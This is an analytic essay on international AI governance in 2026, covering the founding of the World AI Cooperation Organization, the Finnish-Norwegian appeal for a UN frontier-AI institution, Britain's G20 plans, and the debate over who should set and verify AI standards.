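Premier Li Qiang announced the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. When Guey and colleagues scored it in June 2026, it had a name, a host city and a statement of purpose, but not yet a treaty. Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The signatories included China, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia.

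On 30 and 31 July, eight more countries signed the agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam (Qianlong, *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》*, 2026). That makes at least 37 signatories. It is unconfirmed whether enough have ratified the agreement for it to take effect.

A signed charter and a list of members would now be worth two points on the scale that Guey and colleagues used. Xinhua's account of the agreement describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation but gives no details of its budget, staff or voting rules. Sceptics of the proposal had already asked who would pay, who would decide, and how an organisation open to everyone could write effective rules.

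Guey and colleagues predicted that the members would be mainly developing countries that the Western-led bodies had left out, that the agreement would set no political condition for joining, and that few members would also belong to the Global Partnership. So far all three predictions look right. None of the 14 signatories named above was among the partnership's 44 members in 2024, and the published descriptions of the agreement mention no test of values. But these 14 are fewer than half of the signatories, and those that Chinese officials and news outlets chose to name may not be typical.

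It is less clear whether WAICO competes with the existing bodies. Political scientists call it competitive regime creation when dissatisfied states build a new institution to contest the rules of the old ones. WAICO partly fits that description because it drops the shared-values test that keeps many states out of Western-led groups. In Shanghai the day after the signing, President Xi Jinping also criticised stretching the concept of national security in AI, according to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026). The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China on national security grounds.

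Other facts suggest cooperation, at least with the UN. The agreement refers to the purposes of the UN Charter. According to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), Secretary-General Guterres attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative. Guey and colleagues think WAICO will most likely become a caucus, where developing countries work out a common position and then take it to larger forums.

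Governments don't seem to feel they must choose between institutions. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, said in Shanghai that WAICO could become a leading institution for global AI. Two months later he signed a Finnish and Norwegian appeal for a possible UN institution. Indonesia, another founding member of WAICO, opened talks on joining the OECD in 2024.

The competition is mainly for members and influence over the agenda. Xi offered developing countries 5,000 places in AI training courses and seminars. That would be about 37 places for each of the 134 countries in the Group of 77 if they were shared equally, which is modest but more concrete than most declarations. Published accounts of the agreement describe no testing of models, so a country could join WAICO for the training and still need Britain or the United States to tell it whether a new American model was dangerous.

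### Demands for a new mandate

Some governments want the UN to do more than its present bodies can. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched their appeal at UN headquarters on 21 September 2026. The first 22 signatories of the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) came from 20 countries and the European Commission. They made requests of three groups:

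- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and enough access for qualified independent evaluators.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN members should explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

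A capability threshold is a level of ability at which states have agreed in advance to act. Someone has to define that level, and someone has to measure whether a model has reached it. Suppose the threshold were completing The Last Ones, UK AISI's simulated corporate network, in at least five of ten attempts. Claude Mythos Preview would have fallen short in April 2026, with three successes, and crossed the threshold in May, when a newer version succeeded six times in UK AISI's tests. An institution without its own testers would have depended on UK AISI for these results, and UK AISI had the model only because Anthropic had supplied it.

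The appeal's wording would allow a weak institution. The institution would "enable" verification, which might mean sending inspectors or only publishing a method for others to use. When a model crossed a threshold, the institution would call a meeting. Støre compared the idea to the IAEA, according to News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026), but the IAEA can inspect nuclear sites because states have signed agreements allowing it to. Hindustan Times (2026) pointed out that the appeal is not binding, creates no agency and specifies no thresholds.

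Compulsory testing appears among the duties of companies, although only a government can make testing compulsory. In November, Australia, one of the signatories, went on to propose a law that would do so.

Five of the Network's ten members are on the list: Australia, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and the European Commission. Britain and the United States, whose institutes have tested unreleased models, are missing, as are China and France. Five of the six states that appear on both published lists for the Paris Call in November had already signed in September, so largely the same governments have backed both appeals.

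Guterres welcomed the appeal the same day. WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026) reported that he also welcomed the UN Panel's newly released first thematic brief, on AI safety and the loss of human control. He encouraged experts from frontier labs and safety institutes to engage with the Panel, which is an attempt at orchestration that uses a hearing before every member state as the incentive.

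The roughly 400 scientists who wrote on 13 October asked for a body with narrower and more practical duties: keeping an incident registry and setting containment standards. There is also a strong case for giving containment to a central body. A registry would need less access to unreleased models than a system of capability thresholds, but without laws requiring companies to report incidents, it would mostly record those from the companies most open about them.

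Developers had made a similar demand earlier in the year. In June, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki proposed an international organisation that could coordinate action, "including slowing frontier development when needed", according to Gizmodo. The week before, Anthropic had said that slowing global development would probably be good if it were possible. Both companies went further than the 22 leaders, who didn't mention slowing down. Companies can more easily support a limit that would also bind their rivals, particularly while no institution exists to impose it.

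Such appeals have often missed their own deadlines. In September 2025, more than 200 people, including ten Nobel laureates and senior staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, called for international "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026, Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* reported. Less than a month remains before that deadline, and neither the September appeal nor the Paris Call sets a red line.

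Britain hopes to use the G20 instead. Prime Minister Burnham told the UN General Assembly that he wanted "a single set of global principles and standards" for frontier AI and would make this the main focus of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, according to LBC. The G20 consists of 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union. Like the G7, it has no charter or permanent secretariat, so it could agree on standards but would need other bodies to apply them.

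The G20 set a precedent in 2019 when its members, including the United States, China and Russia, endorsed AI principles drawn from the OECD's new recommendation. Those principles were general and non-binding, and they did not require companies to show their models to anyone. Burnham may get principles easily, but standards for frontier AI may be very hard to get because they would affect particular companies, most of them American, and President Trump has said he would resist attempts to rein in what he calls super intelligence.

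### Who has the right to decide

Universal bodies usually justify their authority on the grounds that the people affected have a say in decisions, while small groups usually argue that their decisions work. AI sharpens the conflict between these claims, because a few countries develop and test the models but almost every country is affected by the results.

In 2024 the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI looked at seven prominent international initiatives outside the UN and found that seven countries took part in all of them, while 118 took part in none. Natorski likewise observes that only a few states participate continuously in the most significant collaborations. The September appeal called for help for every region, but its first list included no Latin American or South Asian country. At the founding of WAICO, Guterres said that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries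 or a handful of companies".

Exclusion can also make the work worse, because testers in a few rich countries may not think to check for the local scams and mistranslations that the UN Panel described.

Defenders of small groups can answer that these groups can grow and that their work can help outsiders. Kenya and Singapore belong to the Network, the September appeal is still open to signatories, and published test results are useful to governments that took no part in the tests. But a country that signs an existing text accepts an agenda that others wrote, and joining the Network gives it no right to other members' test results.

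Developing countries clearly share the priority of access to AI, but they don't agree on a single remedy. Guey and colleagues gave their highest score for development to both the African Union's strategy and the 2025 statement by the BRICS group, which includes Brazil, India, China and South Africa. Governments have made different choices about institutions. Tanzania joined WAICO, while Kenya and South Africa signed the September appeal. It is too early to say what many others will choose, since the UN's July meeting was their first debate on AI governance.

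The main practical objection to universal bodies is that they are slow. UN members agreed in September 2024 to create a scientific panel, and its preliminary report appeared 21 months later. The interim Safety Report appeared about six and a half months after the Bletchley summit of November 2023. Developers can release several generations of models in the extra time the UN took. However, the UN spent much of the 21 months negotiating the Panel's terms and choosing its members, and it won't have to repeat all of that for each report.

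Size is only part of the reason for the delay. WAICO went from announcement to a treaty with 29 signatures in about a year, because one powerful government drove the process and the agreement apparently placed few obligations on its signatories. A universal body that could inspect laboratories would take much longer, since each government would first want to know what the inspectors could see.

American opposition is an obstacle to an AI treaty or inspection system. Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to assert central control over AI. The United States couldn't stop the General Assembly from appointing the UN Panel, because it has one vote there, like every other member state. But a treaty doesn't bind a country that refuses to join it, and an inspection system without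 the United States would miss most of the leading developers.

American opposition at the UN is often given as a reason to work in small groups, but these groups also depend on American consent. In September 2026, the White House interrupted UK AISI's access to new American models without any treaty or vote.

Chinese experts have made the fullest case for putting the UN at the centre. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2025) led *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, a study for the Beijing-based World Internet Conference. The contributors came mostly from Chinese institutes and companies, including Alibaba Cloud and Tencent, along with some European, Russian, Brazilian and other experts. The study argues that AI risks cross borders, so no single country's rules can contain them and no country can escape the effects. It also argues that export controls and technological blockades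 treat AI as a contest with one winner, which makes governments less willing to cooperate on safety.

The argument from shared risk is good, particularly for containment. The evidence for urgency is weaker. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh cite a rise in recorded AI incidents from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024, but some of that increase may come from wider use of AI and closer attention to its failures. The figures also come from an OECD monitor, so the case for a UN-centred system relies on data from an organisation of mostly wealthy countries.

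Critics can also point out that China calls the UN the main venue for global rules but has founded a separate organisation, WAICO, in Shanghai. Supporters can reply that WAICO prepares developing countries to take part in UN debates, the role Guey and colleagues consider most likely. China was also not on the first list of signatories to the September appeal, even though the signatories wanted UN members to explore a new institution. It may have objected to the demands for compulsory testing and outside evaluators, or to European governments leading the initiative. It is therefore unclear whether China would accept any verification by a UN body inside Chinese laboratories.
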